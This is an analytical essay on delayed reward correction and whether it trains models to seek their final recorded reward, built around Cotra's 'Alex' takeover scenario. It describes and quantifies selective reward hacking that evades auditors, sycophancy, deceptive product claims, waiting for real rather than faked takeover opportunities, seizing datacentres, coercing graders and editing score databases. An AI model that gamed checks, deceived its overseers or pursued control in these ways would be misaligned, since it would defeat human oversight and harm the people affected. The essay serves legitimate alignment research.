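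In a test on a four-legged robot, rescoring clearly improved the results. On three walking and running tasks, the full method, using 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher, did as well as training directly on the true reward. It also helped with a small case of reward hacking, in which a two-legged robot trained on a hand-written reward got top scores while walking on only one leg. When trained with the full method on 200 judgements from a person, the robot learned to use both legs.

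PEBBLE comes close to exact correction because it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that follows from each action. It then adjusts the robot's policy towards actions with high predictions. If the stored reward for an action changes from 1 to −2, further training moves the critic's prediction towards −2, however many earlier updates used the old reward. GRPO has no critic, so it lacks this correction. PEBBLE therefore shows that routine rescoring can work, but not that it would be as easy for the language models that companies train today.

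Online advertising is an older and more exact parallel. A company wants to predict whether a person will click on an advertisement or buy something, but the purchase may come days later. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) examines a method in which each example first enters training as a failure. If the person responds, the system trains on the same example again as a success. This second update adds to the first instead of replacing it, so the false failure still counts unless the system adjusts the weights of the examples.

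*Real Negatives Matter* (2021) compared several such schemes. A version that never corrected the labels of late purchases did poorly, especially on a dataset where only 35% of purchases came within 15 minutes. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) proves that its corrected training objective equals, on average, the objective with the true labels, which is the counterpart of an exact correction. These systems predict what people do and don't choose actions to influence their own scores, but they show that companies had a commercial reason to revise labels long before concerns arose about language models concealing their cheating.

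### Feedback with hindsight

Developers can also give the evaluator information about consequences before the first score, so that nothing has to be revised later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise customers. In one setting, a second language model plays a shopper who asks about three products. The chatbot can see all the products' features, while the shopper has to rely on the chatbot. The shopper decides what to buy and compares the chatbot's answers.

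When this simulated shopper gave feedback straight after the conversation, a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B learned to exaggerate. In one case the shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did. The researchers also measured how well the shopper fared. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. As training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while this score fell below zero.

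In the other condition, the system simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for feedback. The shopper now learned that the television lacked 8K and gave the chatbot a lower rating. Training then improved both satisfaction and the real outcome, and the chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K.

Here the model gets one score, from an evaluator who knows more, and trains on it once, so no earlier score is replaced. If the simulation is good, that score is close to what a later audit would have given, and the delivered and final recorded rewards agree more often. But the simulation can still miss problems. A simulated customer who runs the repaired program only on familiar inputs would be satisfied with the hard-coded outputs, which also passed the original tests.

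### Would developers revise rewards as a matter of course?

In 2022, Cotra and Peter McCluskey disagreed about how common revision would be. McCluskey expected a short-sighted Alex because near-term results would be easier to train for and a company in a race would favour training it could do quickly. He saw Shulman's idea of retroactive punishment as one way to make a model more far-sighted, but thought it was far from the default.

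Cotra replied that retroactive editing was "actually pretty default". She thought developers could use later information to improve their evaluation of everything the model did, not only to punish misdeeds. Scores based on that information would teach the model to plan further ahead, a skill Magma would badly want. She didn't think this would slow developers down, since they could always train on their best guess first. McCluskey answered that she seemed to know more about it than he did.

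So far, the published methods fit McCluskey's expectation better, since most use an episode soon after it is collected and don't return to it. Cotra is right that using a best guess avoids delaying the first update, but to correct it later, the company has to keep the episode, pay someone to judge it again and use the result to update a model that has since changed. Her argument gets stronger as tasks get longer, because a score given at the end of a month-long project may miss most of what matters, and new attempts take more resources.

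Companies have disclosed some training on delayed feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, which typically come within an hour of a suggested edit. The company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours. It works this fast partly to keep the data on-policy or nearly so. The developers expect future agents to work for hours before a user judges the result, and they are adapting the system to feedback that comes less often but covers a complete piece of work.

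Jackson and colleagues also report that a mistake in choosing which episodes reach the update changed what Composer learned. Cursor originally discarded interactions in which Composer issued a broken tool command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including such interactions in training as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues describe the fix as a change to the training rules and mention no rescoring of past interactions.

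OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The company responded by changing the model's instructions and then restoring an earlier version, which removed the bad changes along with any good ones. OpenAI's account doesn't describe anyone rescoring the flattering answers and training the model on the new scores.

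Neither company has ruled the practice out, and both had reasons to write about other things. AI companies haven't disclosed how often or how late they change the scores of old episodes, or whether they then update the model again, correct the original update, or only log the new score.

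## Why might training produce a model that aims at the final record?

Suppose that a company does correct old scores and train on the corrections. Cotra expects the model to aim at its final recorded reward after that, not to give up hacking. Her argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* has seven steps:

1. Developers catch the model hacking its reward and change that episode's score to a large negative number.
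2. They search the model's past for similar episodes and penalise those too. They also set traps, in which the model seems to have a chance to cheat.
3. Some hacks still escape them.
4. The model can tell which of its hacks people are likely to find.
5. A policy of avoiding only those hacks therefore earns more final reward than a policy of never hacking.
6. Training moves the model towards the policy that earns more.
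7. The model ends up trying to get a high final recorded reward.

The first six steps concern what the developers do, what the model can do, and which behaviour training favours. Only the seventh is about the model's motive. Cotra is agnostic about motive, although her appendix describes Alex as changing "the notion of 'reward' that it's maximizing". Most of the objections below are to the seventh step, which a reader can doubt while accepting the first six.

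### Which hacks would escape?

Developers can most directly deter hacks they might not detect by setting traps. Cotra imagines researchers giving Alex what looks like a chance to break into the website where evaluators enter scores, and to change every score to the maximum. They penalise Alex if it takes the chance, and reward it if it refuses or checks with a person. She expects this to deter some real hacks, including some that would have succeeded, because Alex couldn't always tell a real opportunity from a trap.

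But people can only build traps out of things they understand. Suppose Alex notices a security flaw that it can recognise only because of something it has learned about computer hardware. If it is fairly confident that no engineer at Magma knows this, it can be fairly confident that nobody there planted the flaw. Cotra compares this to AlphaGo, which knows things about the board game go that no person knows. She expects such opportunities to become more common as Alex does more research. To remove them, people would have to learn each new thing at about the same time as Alex, or find a way to read its intentions directly.

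That example needs a model that knows more than any person in at least one area, but a model could often guess its chances with much less knowledge. Someone will probably read a short change to a payment system line by line, but probably won't read the eighth helper function in a long file of generated code. Cotra also expects Alex to pick up cues about what kind of person will evaluate an episode and whether the episode is an unusual test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from the team that measured reward seeking in o3, describes a similar possibility, in which a model learns that graders check for different things in different kinds of task and adjusts its work to each. Penalties in one kind of task would then teach it little about how to behave in another.

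### Three policies compared

Suppose that in the repair task the final reward is 0.5 for an honest partial repair, 1 for a trick that nobody finds and −2 for a trick that the engineer finds, and that the company corrects its updates exactly. The engineer finds a trick with probability 0.9 in 80% of situations and with probability 0.02 in the other 20%. The trick's expected final reward is then $1 - 3 \times 0.9 = -1.7$ where discovery is likely and $1 - 3 \times 0.02 = 0.94$ where it is unlikely.

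| Policy | Discovery likely (80% of situations) | Discovery unlikely (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hack | −1.7 | 0.94 | −1.17 |
| Never hack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Hack only where discovery is unlikely | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

Selective hacking earns about 0.09 more per episode than honesty. The penalties have reduced hacking from every episode to one in five, but the improvement would look much larger to the developers. The engineer finds a trick in 72% of episodes when the model always hacks, but in only 0.4% when it hacks selectively, even though the selective model hacks 50 times as often as she detects.

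The advantage of selective hacking over honesty is

$$A = q\,(1 - 3p - h),$$

where $q$ is the share of situations in which discovery is unlikely, $p$ is the probability of discovery there, and $h$ is the score for honest work. Here it is $0.2 \times (1 - 0.06 - 0.5) = 0.088$.

Better audits can stop the selective model from hacking. Once the engineer finds more than one in six tricks even in the situations where she used to find one in fifty, the selective model behaves just like the honest one.

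The advantage also shrinks as the model gets better at the task. If honest repairs score 0.9, selective hacking gains only 0.008 per episode, and if they score above 0.94, it gains nothing. So the argument applies best to tasks the model can't yet do well honestly.

High honest scores may give less protection than the formula suggests, because group relative policy optimisation divides by the spread of scores within each group of attempts. Suppose a group has three honest repairs that score 0.95 and one undiscovered trick that scores 1. The trick's normalised score is about +1.7, the same as if the honest repairs had scored 0.5. When the engineer finds the trick and the system recalculates the group, the trick gets about −1.7, however large the penalty was. If the engineer finds the trick one time in fifty, training still strongly reinforces it on average, even though its average final reward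 of 0.94 is lower than what honest work earns.

### How good does the model's judgement have to be?

Cotra argues that even if developers removed every hack that raises a model's score, an honest model would only match the score of one that plays the training game. A model that plays the game can do honest work whenever that scores highest, so it never has to score lower than the honest model. Scores alone would then not determine which kind of model training produces.

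That is true of a model that judges its chances perfectly, but one that makes mistakes can do worse than an honest model. With the numbers above, a trick gains 0.44 over honest work when discovery is unlikely and loses 2.2 when discovery is likely. Risky situations are also four times as common as safe ones, so if the selective model mistakes one in twenty of them for safe, it loses its entire advantage. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds only if the model predicts its auditors quite well, unless the penalties are small or safe opportunities are common.

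This could make it hard for training to reach the selective policy at all. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Cotra's post, pointed out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, takes a nearly continuous path rather than jumping straight to the highest-scoring program. He assumed that abilities change gradually along that path. If so, a model would presumably be bad at judging its chances before it became good at it, and penalties in the meantime would push it towards honesty.

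A reply by the commenter dsj describes how a model might avoid this stage. The model learns to plan for reward on harmless tasks. It sometimes considers deceiving people but correctly decides that it isn't skilled enough to get away with it. Meanwhile it gets better at understanding people, because this helps with ordinary work such as clearing up misunderstandings about science. Eventually it decides that the risk is low, tries a deception and earns a high reward, without ever having made a clumsy attempt that the developers could penalise. As dsj says, though, the scenario assumes that the model is already trying to get reward, so it can't explain where that aim came from.

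### Wanting the record or using it

The reward is one step in a chain of causes. When the model makes a good repair, the engineer approves and gives it a high score. The score leads to an update that strengthens the model's current tendencies, and those tendencies shape the models the company uses later. A model could aim at any of these steps, or at something it hopes later models will achieve. As long as each step leads to the next, it would behave the same way in every case.

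The Alex that wants to discover all the secrets of the universe has its goal at the far end of this chain. A high score that developers later reverse does little to help it reach that goal, so it aims at the final recorded reward as firmly as an Alex that values the number itself. The two would differ only over corrections that have no further consequences, such as changes that Magma made to a retired model's scores for a historical study.

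*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* proposes a way to test whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to a long-term goal. A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. If it seeks reward as a means, it should also respond to changes in its beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goal. The paper says current models probably try to please the grader for its own sake, but results from the same team fit both explanations. A model's written reasoning may not settle the question either, because it can mention the grader without explaining why the model wants to please it.

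### Cotra's ranking of motives

In a comment, Cotra ranks drives by how reliably they guide a model to a high final reward. She puts a drive for the final reward "after all edits" at the top, together with drives for anything that follows from it, such as a future full of paperclips. Drives that usually lead to high reward, which might include helping people, come next. Drives that help only a little or only in some situations rank below those, and drives that lower the reward rank last.

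She expects drives higher on the list to override lower ones when they conflict, because the higher ones track what training rewards more closely. The top group is also large, since it includes every long-term goal a model could advance by getting a high score. She still expects the psychology of AI systems to be messy, and doesn't think the first very powerful ones will neatly maximise a single quantity.

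A model that aims only to help its user never hacks and earns an average reward of 0.5. A model that aims at the final recorded reward hacks selectively and averages 0.59, while one that aims at the delivered reward always hacks and averages −1.17. Aiming at the delivered reward therefore does much worse than aiming to help, even though it sounds closer to aiming at the final reward. If a company revises scores often enough and penalises hacks heavily, training should favour models that work honestly or aim at the final record over models that aim at the delivered reward.

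The ranking doesn't determine which of the top motives a model would have. Redwood Research divides these motives, which score about equally well, into three families. The first is simple motives, such as wanting a high score or wanting something very close to it. The second is scheming, and the third is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Redwood Research gives one reason to expect a model that simply wants a high score rather than one that schemes. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning, because it values a high score only as a way to serve a long-term goal. If that step never changes what the model does in training, it may fade away. One reason to expect a schemer instead is that Cotra's top group contains far more long-term goals than ways to value the score itself. Nobody knows how to weigh these two arguments.

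Penalizing reward-seeking could also select for patient models, including those that wait for their final score. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training against the reward-seekers they notice, those that remain may be more patient, or less willing to believe what developers tell them.

Training selects for behavior only through the scores used in updates. Redwood Research (2026) argues that training would remove a reward-seeker's concern for reward that doesn't reinforce its current actions, because that concern would sometimes lower its reward in the current episode. Training would also remove concern about edits to the recorded reward that are never used in updates, if that concern ever lowered the model's reward during training. If it never did, training would not remove it.

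### Does reward make a model want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the seventh step doesn't follow from the others. In a comment under Cotra's post, he asked why a model would come to value reward just because reward had strengthened the computations that led to some event, such as a person smiling. Cotra answered that she was talking about behaviour. A capable model can work out which actions would earn the most reward, just as it can solve a mathematics problem, and she expects training to push it to use that ability.

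Turner then asked where the selection would come from, since developers wouldn't throw away an impressive system just because it missed some reward at one step. Cotra replied that she meant selection by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights without anyone deciding to discard a model. Turner also offered a counterexample: neuroscientists know that stimulating certain brain regions produces a strong reward, and human brains very likely learn partly by reinforcement, but neuroscientists don't wire up their own brains.

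Turner made the general argument in a 2022 essay. He wrote that a reward changes the model by strengthening whatever computations came before it, rather than by describing a goal to the model. A desire for reward could become the model's main motive only if those computations included thoughts about reward early in training, before other motives took hold. But he argued that the model wouldn't yet know what reward is at that stage. People similarly come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that their brains have a reward system.

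One commenter on the essay replied that a model that chooses actions for their expected reward would tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task, so gradient descent would favour the first model over time. Early exploration would lead a model to value completing the task only if the reward and the task matched perfectly in practice. They don't match in the repair example, where a trick earns more than honest work in a fifth of all situations.

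When language models became known for reward hacking, many people thought this refuted Turner's essay. He replied in a later post that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test outputs into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function. Turner thinks nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. He cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a study of reward tampering in which, by his account, a Claude model almost never changed its own reward function.

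Under this classification, selective hacking is still specification gaming. A model that hard-codes outputs only where nobody will look has learned when a trick works, and it doesn't have to aim at the number for its own sake. Turner's objection doesn't affect the first six steps of Cotra's argument, but it does rule out the direct inference from "training rewarded this behaviour" to "the model aims at the reward".

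Turner has since given up one of his own arguments, and he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner said he hadn't understood this in 2022. One worry is that the text includes many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, and that models may come to imitate them.

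Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser unless developers aim for one. Part of his test is whether a model, given a choice between reward for an unfinished task and a finished task with no reward, picks the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task. For the final recorded reward, the equivalent choice would be between a real repair that gets no credit in the record and a permanently high score with no repair. Turner also warns against taking a model's statements about reward at face value. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training data, or it may want reward as a means or as an end.

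### A longer horizon with a kinder goal

A commenter called "Not Relevant" accepted more of the argument than Turner but expected a different motive. The commenter first objected that a model would care about retroactive edits only if it had learned to value reward for its own sake, and that a model that valued something people consistently reward, such as not hurting anyone, would not care about them. Cotra replied that wanting anything that results from reward would also be enough to make a model care about the edits. She suggested that when developers correct a score and train on it, the update might make the model care a bit more about its long-run reward after editing, or about something that results from that reward.

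The commenter then agreed that corrections could make models aim for things further in the future. But the models might aim for a long-term version of "make humans smile more", such as people's lasting approval or their wellbeing, and neither goal would have to involve a database.

Training treats approval and wellbeing differently because they come at different points in the chain. A model that wants lasting approval will use the trick where discovery is unlikely, because the engineer will probably never think less of it. It earns 0.59, the same as a model that aims at the final record, so training favors one over the other only when the record and people's opinions disagree. A model that cares about its user's wellbeing makes an honest repair even when nobody will check. It earns 0.5, so training works against it where hacks earn more reward.

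Cotra makes a related point about benevolent goals in general. She thinks a desire to help people is more likely to arise than a desire for paperclips, because it would probably raise a model's reward early in training. But a model that acted on this desire straightforwardly would lose reward whenever the most helpful action wasn't the one that most pleased the evaluator. To keep both the goal and a top score, the model would have to act exactly as if it were maximising reward. Developers could then replace the benevolent goal with almost any other and see no change in the model's behaviour in the laboratory.

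The more often a kind motive lowers the model's reward, the more pressure training puts on that motive. "Not Relevant" thought such conflicts would be very rare, perhaps caused only by operator errors or freak events such as cosmic rays. A model that had already learned reliable ways to do what people wanted would then have little reason to change. Cotra disagreed, writing that in almost every complex episode a model could score a little higher by saying what evaluators wanted to hear, playing to their political or emotional biases, or covering up small flaws.

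The commenter found this "pretty convincing" but asked whether a model would learn each of these tricks separately and add it to its existing motives, or derive them all by thinking about its reward. Some research suggests that a model that already predicts well may not switch to a better rule, even if that rule is simpler. Research on "grokking", in which a model suddenly learns a more general rule late in training, suggests the opposite.

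Neither side showed how often such conflicts occur in real training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* gives a reason to expect the pressure to last where they do occur. Developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward, and training reinforces the model's choice each time it correctly sees that the rewarded behaviour differs from the intended one and chooses the rewarded one.

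### Are there enough revisions to shape a motive?

When revisions are rare, a model can do best by hacking all the time rather than selectively. If the engineer finds tricks with probability 0.1, not 0.9, in the 80% of situations where discovery is likelier, a trick earns an average of 0.7 there. A model that always hacks then averages 0.75 overall, more than a model that is always honest or honest only in some situations. Models that want the delivered reward and models that want the final recorded reward would both always hack, so training doesn't favour either motive. Cotra's argument works only if developers find more than one trick in six in some situations and fewer than that in others.

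Even if revisions are frequent at first, they can become rare once the model learns from them. At the original rates, a model that always hacks has 72% of its scores revised, so the difference between the first score and the last matters in most of its training. After it learns to hack selectively, only one episode in 250 has its score revised. In the rest, the two scores are the same, and a model that once aimed at the final record could drift towards another motive that produces the same behaviour. The penalties would return if it went back to hacking everywhere, but training would hardly ever distinguish a lasting aim at the final record from any other reason to hack selectively.

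Routine revision of scores could partly explain why training would produce a model that aims at the final record. Cotra expected developers to revise scores routinely, though published training methods show little sign of this. If developers also adjusted scores for ordinary work, up as well as down, a model would repeatedly see its first score change, even if no one caught it using a trick.

### Habits instead of aims

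A selective hacker might also be acting from habit, without aiming at any kind of reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always tells the test program to skip difficult tests. A model in the repair task could similarly learn to hard-code outputs when the prompt lists every test and doesn't mention a reviewer. If those cues matched the engineer's habits well enough, the model would earn about 0.59 without knowing that anyone could change a score.

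Cotra expects habits to work less well as training tasks become more varied. A model that has seen only a few kinds of task can memorise what gets rewarded in each. She argues that in an unfamiliar task, a model that works out how to get the most reward should do better than one that follows a rule such as "do something basically reasonable", and that its advantage should grow as unfamiliar tasks become more common. Redwood Research adds that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere, because every kind of task can strengthen it. Fixed habits also become less reliable each time the engineer discovers a new trick and changes what she looks for, whereas a model that reasons about her can adjust as soon as it learns of the change.

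Habits formed early in training could also favour honesty. A model would presumably be clumsy at first, and developers would catch most of its attempts to cheat. It might learn an aversion to cheating that lasted after it became skilled enough to get away with it. Cotra considers a comparison with children, who learn not to steal while adults can easily catch them, and most of whom grow up without looking for chances to steal.

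She doubts that this would protect a model like Alex. Many other likes and dislikes could have raised its reward early on, and an aversion to tricks would have to survive long training in which tricks kept earning reward. Alex would also start reinforcement learning already knowing a great deal, perhaps including a good understanding of reward, so it might never go through anything like a childhood. Højmark and colleagues raise a similar concern about later corrections, which may change what a model believes its graders reward without changing what it prefers.

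One of the things Cotra says would change her mind is stronger arguments that a model would carry habits, rather than goals, from training into deployment.

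## What would such a model do, and why is that a risk?

A model that learned to aim at its final recorded reward would often behave better than one that aims at the delivered reward. For example, two models might be equally good at repairing programs and both have accurate information about how the company checks their work. The delivered-reward seeker aims for the score that the tests give tonight, while the final-reward seeker aims for the score that stands after every correction.

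| Situation | Delivered-reward seeker | Final-reward seeker |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer will read the code tomorrow | Hard-codes the expected outputs | Repairs what it can |
| One of the tests is wrong, and a reviewer may restore the lost marks | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | Leaves the test failing and explains why, if the reviewer is likely enough to agree |
| The company keeps a log of every command for a year | Ignores the log | Avoids commands that would look bad in it, or looks for a way to change it |
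| The grading website has a security hole, and the security team reads the access records once a month | Breaks in and raises its score | Breaks in only if it expects nobody to notice |

Suppose that satisfying the faulty test earns 0.5. Leaving it failing earns 0.2 tonight, but a reviewer who agrees with the model will later raise that to 0.9. If the reviewer agrees with probability $u$, leaving the test failing earns $0.2 + 0.7u$ on average, so the final-reward seeker does this once $u$ is above 43%. The delivered-reward seeker never does, because it compares only tonight's 0.2 with 0.5. Developers want models to point out faulty tests, so they would prefer the final-reward seeker here. But Cotra saw that the same willingness to accept a low score could be dangerous, because a model might take a series of low-scoring actions that ended with it in control of the datacentre, where it could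 raise the episode's score itself.

A final-reward seeker has to predict what later reviewers could find in its transcripts, because a better grader next year might catch a deception that today's engineer missed. It also has reason to consider how long the company keeps transcripts and whether there are backups it can't reach.

Cotra was unsure how often Alex would exploit security holes in the laboratory. Alex might edit the record of its own predictions once it knew what had happened, or send its human graders a fake attention check telling them to enter a "thumbs up". It might also bribe an employee with ideas good enough to earn them a promotion. If it were caught, it would probably face a large penalty or a bigger retraining project. She thought Alex might take such opportunities if it cared about short-term reward for its own sake, but avoid them if it cared about something longer-term.

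### Why the final-reward seeker looks safer in tests

Developers can expose a delivered-reward seeker by reading what it did after it has received its score. This doesn't work on a final-reward seeker, which behaves well whenever it expects someone to read its work later. In the earlier example, the engineer found tricks in 72% of episodes when the model always hacked, but in only 0.4% when it hacked selectively. A company choosing between the two models on those figures would deploy the selective one.

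Cotra worried that results like these could stay ambiguous for years, and that optimists and pessimists could both cite them as support. If safety training works, researchers will see bad behaviour in weaker models, train it out and find less of it over time. They will see the same thing if models have learned to anticipate the tests.

Developers could offer a model a fake chance to take over and see whether it accepts, but a capable model might wait for a sign that is too expensive to fake. Cotra gives an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in which the sign is the factoring of a certain extremely large number. Someone will probably factor it one day, but doing so just for a training exercise would cost too much. A commenter called Yitz doubted that even this would convince a model, because it couldn't rule out being in a historical experiment run thousands of years after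 people had factored the number.

### Patience after a warning sign

Penalties could have the same effect on attempts to seize power as on smaller tricks. In Cotra's scenario, Alex misjudges its chances and tries something too early, such as planned violence or getting around Magma's security, and Magma catches it. Magma could shut Alex down, but a competitor might then deploy a similar or more dangerous system. Instead, Magma responds as it does to smaller tricks, with penalties, searches and traps.

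Cotra expects these corrections to greatly reduce the bad behaviour that Magma can detect. But if an attempt leaves Magma unable to change the score, Magma can't penalise it. The corrections therefore teach Alex to avoid attempts that fail, which she thinks would make it "more patient and calculating" and leave researchers with fewer warning signs.

A commenter under her post thought Alex would never make the early attempt, because waiting would mean only some months or years of imperfect scores, while it could lose far more if the attempt failed. This argument is stronger for a final-reward seeker, which loses very little by waiting because whoever controls the record next year can also raise today's score. A delivered-reward seeker loses something in every episode it waits, because nothing can improve a score after delivery.

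Waiting is still risky for Alex, because Magma might improve its security or replace Alex with a model that has other aims. Copies of Alex working on different tasks might also estimate their chances of success differently, and the most overconfident one could act first. That might warn developers, but they would learn more about that copy's poor judgement than about how many others were waiting.

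A model that wants a high score as a means to something else has a reason to be patient. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes such a model as reasoning, "I will please oversight now, in order to accomplish some other thing later". The paper presents this as the strongest case for expecting reward-seeking to make a model harder to correct in training.

### Why control of the record is worth having

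In Cotra's argument for an eventual takeover, Alex could give itself the highest possible score every time if it permanently controlled its own rewards. It can't get that while people set the scores, because training works by giving higher scores to better results, and nothing would push Alex to improve if it always got the maximum. People also sometimes give a low score by mistake. As Alex becomes more capable, its chance of a successful takeover rises, until trying has a higher expected reward than continuing to do what people want.

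Cotra expects deployment to improve Alex's chances. Magma connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to the internet. The copies work much faster than people, and some of their research improves computer chips and training methods, so Magma can run more and better copies. People can no longer follow individual decisions and increasingly reward the copies on rough measures, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra compares Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened until 2022.

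One commenter found the deployment the least believable part of Cotra's scenario, saying that executives at large technology companies were already terrified of releasing open-ended systems that act in the real world. Companies have become less cautious since then. Cursor, for example, trains its coding model on how users respond to its work. Cotra's scenario still gives the copies much more freedom than Cursor's model has, and her argument depends on that freedom.

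Alex's method would depend on what it took its reward to be. If it wanted a high number in the database, it could seize the datacentre. If it wanted certain people to enter the number, it could take them hostage and fight off any rescue. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already warned that an agent whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. If Alex wanted people to believe it was doing a good job, it could show them fake logs and bug reports, or change their beliefs with drugs or brain surgery. Cotra emphasises that Alex would be generalising well, because it would have learned to get high rewards in unfamiliar situations and would be doing so again.

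Another commenter asked why Alex would need to control humanity when it could control the datacentre or just Magma. Part of the answer is that Alex aims for a high final score, so a number it writes into the database counts only if it stays there. People outside could retake the building and change the number, or destroy the building. In another exchange, Cotra said that by "takeover" she meant whatever AI systems do to stop people from taking back control while the systems are still vulnerable. She thought this would probably involve some violence, perhaps on the scale of past conquests by technologically stronger groups, but wasn't confident that it would end in human extinction.

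There are easier ways to get a high score than conquering the world. A model could change one entry in the database where scores are recorded. If nobody ever notices and the new score stands, the model gets as much reward for that episode as it would from conquering the world. A model that can't yet take over a company might still be able to do this.

### When would an attempt pay?

The same calculation applies to a hidden edit and a coup. Suppose success gives a final reward of 1, failure gives −2, and ordinary play earns 0.59, the average for a model that hacks selectively. If an attempt succeeds with probability $s$, its expected reward is

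$$s - 2(1-s) = 3s - 2,$$

which is more than 0.59 once $s$ is above about 86%. More generally, if ordinary play earns $o$ and a failed attempt earns $-F$, trying pays only if the probability of failure is below

$$\frac{1-o}{1+F}.$$

| Reward for ordinary play | Score after a failed attempt | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | −2 | 86% |
| 0.59 | −10 | 96% |
| 0.95 | −2 | 98% |
| 0.95 | −10 | 99.5% |

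A harsher penalty makes the model wait for better odds, but no finite penalty removes the motive as long as ordinary play earns less than 1. The delay could still be useful. If Alex's probability of failure halved every year, changing the penalty from −2 to −10 would postpone the attempt by a little under two years. If the odds are still improving and the opportunity will stay open, the model may do even better by waiting well past the threshold.

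Doubt about whether an opportunity is real also counts as a risk of failure. With a penalty of −10 and an ordinary reward of 0.59, a model that estimates even a 4% chance of a trap set by developers would not take the opportunity. So it would matter if developers could never fully fake a takeover opportunity. But if Yitz is right and a model can never rule out a test, that doubt might restrain it even when the opportunity is real.

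### Does a limit on reward make the gamble unattractive?

The calculation assumes that no score can be higher than 1. If Alex could enter a score of one million and valued it a million times as much as a score of 1, trying would be worthwhile even with a chance of success of only about three in a million. A cap on reward removes the reason to make attempts that are very unlikely to succeed, but not the reason to try when success is likely.

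Developers could reduce the incentive further by giving almost the maximum reward for ordinary work. Cotra replies that they can't always give the maximum, because training has to distinguish better work from worse. In group relative policy optimisation, for example, if all four attempts in a group score 1, each score equals the average and the update is zero.

But this shows only that ordinary rewards must vary, not that they must be far below the maximum. Developers could compress all ordinary scores from 0–1 into 0.95–1. The best attempt would still score highest, and a model that took the numbers at face value would risk a penalty of −2 only if its chance of success were at least 98%.

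It is less clear that this would make the model safer in practice. Group relative policy optimisation divides by the spread of scores, so compressing the ordinary scores wouldn't change its updates. Any extra caution would have to come from the model knowing the new scale and reasoning about it. Penalties have a similar problem, since −2 and −10 can produce the same update, as in the earlier group with one discovered trick. The thresholds therefore apply better to a model that reasons about the recorded numbers than to one that has only learned which behaviour earns more.

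An agent can neglect its task for another source of reward even when that reward is capped. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm, to train small agents that received a signal for relieving a need, with a provable limit on how much reward the signal could bring. In both tasks, the agents ended their episodes with the need relieved and the task unsolved, even though solving it would have earned more reward at every setting the researchers checked. Training had settled on the easier source of reward, which a calculation of the best choice would not have predicted. A modest penalty for resetting the signal made the agents return to the task.

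Redwood Research compares a model that wants reward to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more willing to work for food, but only while it thinks obeying the trainer is the best way to get some. If the trainer can't see it, or there is a spilled bag of food nearby, a hungry dog is less helpful. This is a reason to reward models generously for work that people can't check closely. But Redwood Research also warns that models that are easy to satisfy are easy for others to recruit, including misaligned AI systems and people who want to seize power. If ordinary work already earns 0.95, a rival can't offer a much higher score, but a rival that might later control the record can threaten a much lower one.

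### Old scores and other AI systems

In a comment under Cotra's post, Carl Shulman describes two effects. One is fear of punishment by the winners of a takeover. The other is that a model trained on revised scores might aim to change all its past scores to the maximum.

A model that wants to change old scores could have much more reason to try to take control of the database that stores them. Suppose it cares equally about 100 episodes with an average score of 0.59. If it succeeded and raised every score to 1, it would gain 41 in total. If it failed and Magma changed only the score of the episode containing the attempt to −2, it would lose an average of 2.59. Trying would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above about 6%, compared with 86% for a model that cared about only one episode. Magma could restore the 86% threshold by changing all 100 scores to −2, but if it trained on those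 scores, it would also discourage whatever good work the model had done.

An on-episode reward seeker doesn't value the other 99 scores, but the threat of punishment could still influence it, because the winners of a takeover might lower the one score it values. Suppose the winners give helpers a score of 1 and everyone else −2. If the takeover fails, Magma catches every helper and gives it −2, while the others keep 0.59. Suppose also that one copy's decision has no effect on the outcome. Without the threat to bystanders, a copy would join only if the takeover had more than an 86% chance of success. With the threat, it would join if the chance were above 46%, because staying out would also risk a score of −2.

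The threat is weaker while a takeover looks unlikely. At a 5% chance of success, helping raises a model's expected reward only if Magma would catch fewer than about 6% of the helpers, assuming those it doesn't catch also keep a reward of 0.59. The winners would also have to keep the old transcripts and bother to punish copies that could no longer affect them. Still, Redwood Research considers it possible that outsiders could use such incentives to influence reward-seeking models without gaining access to the company that trains them.

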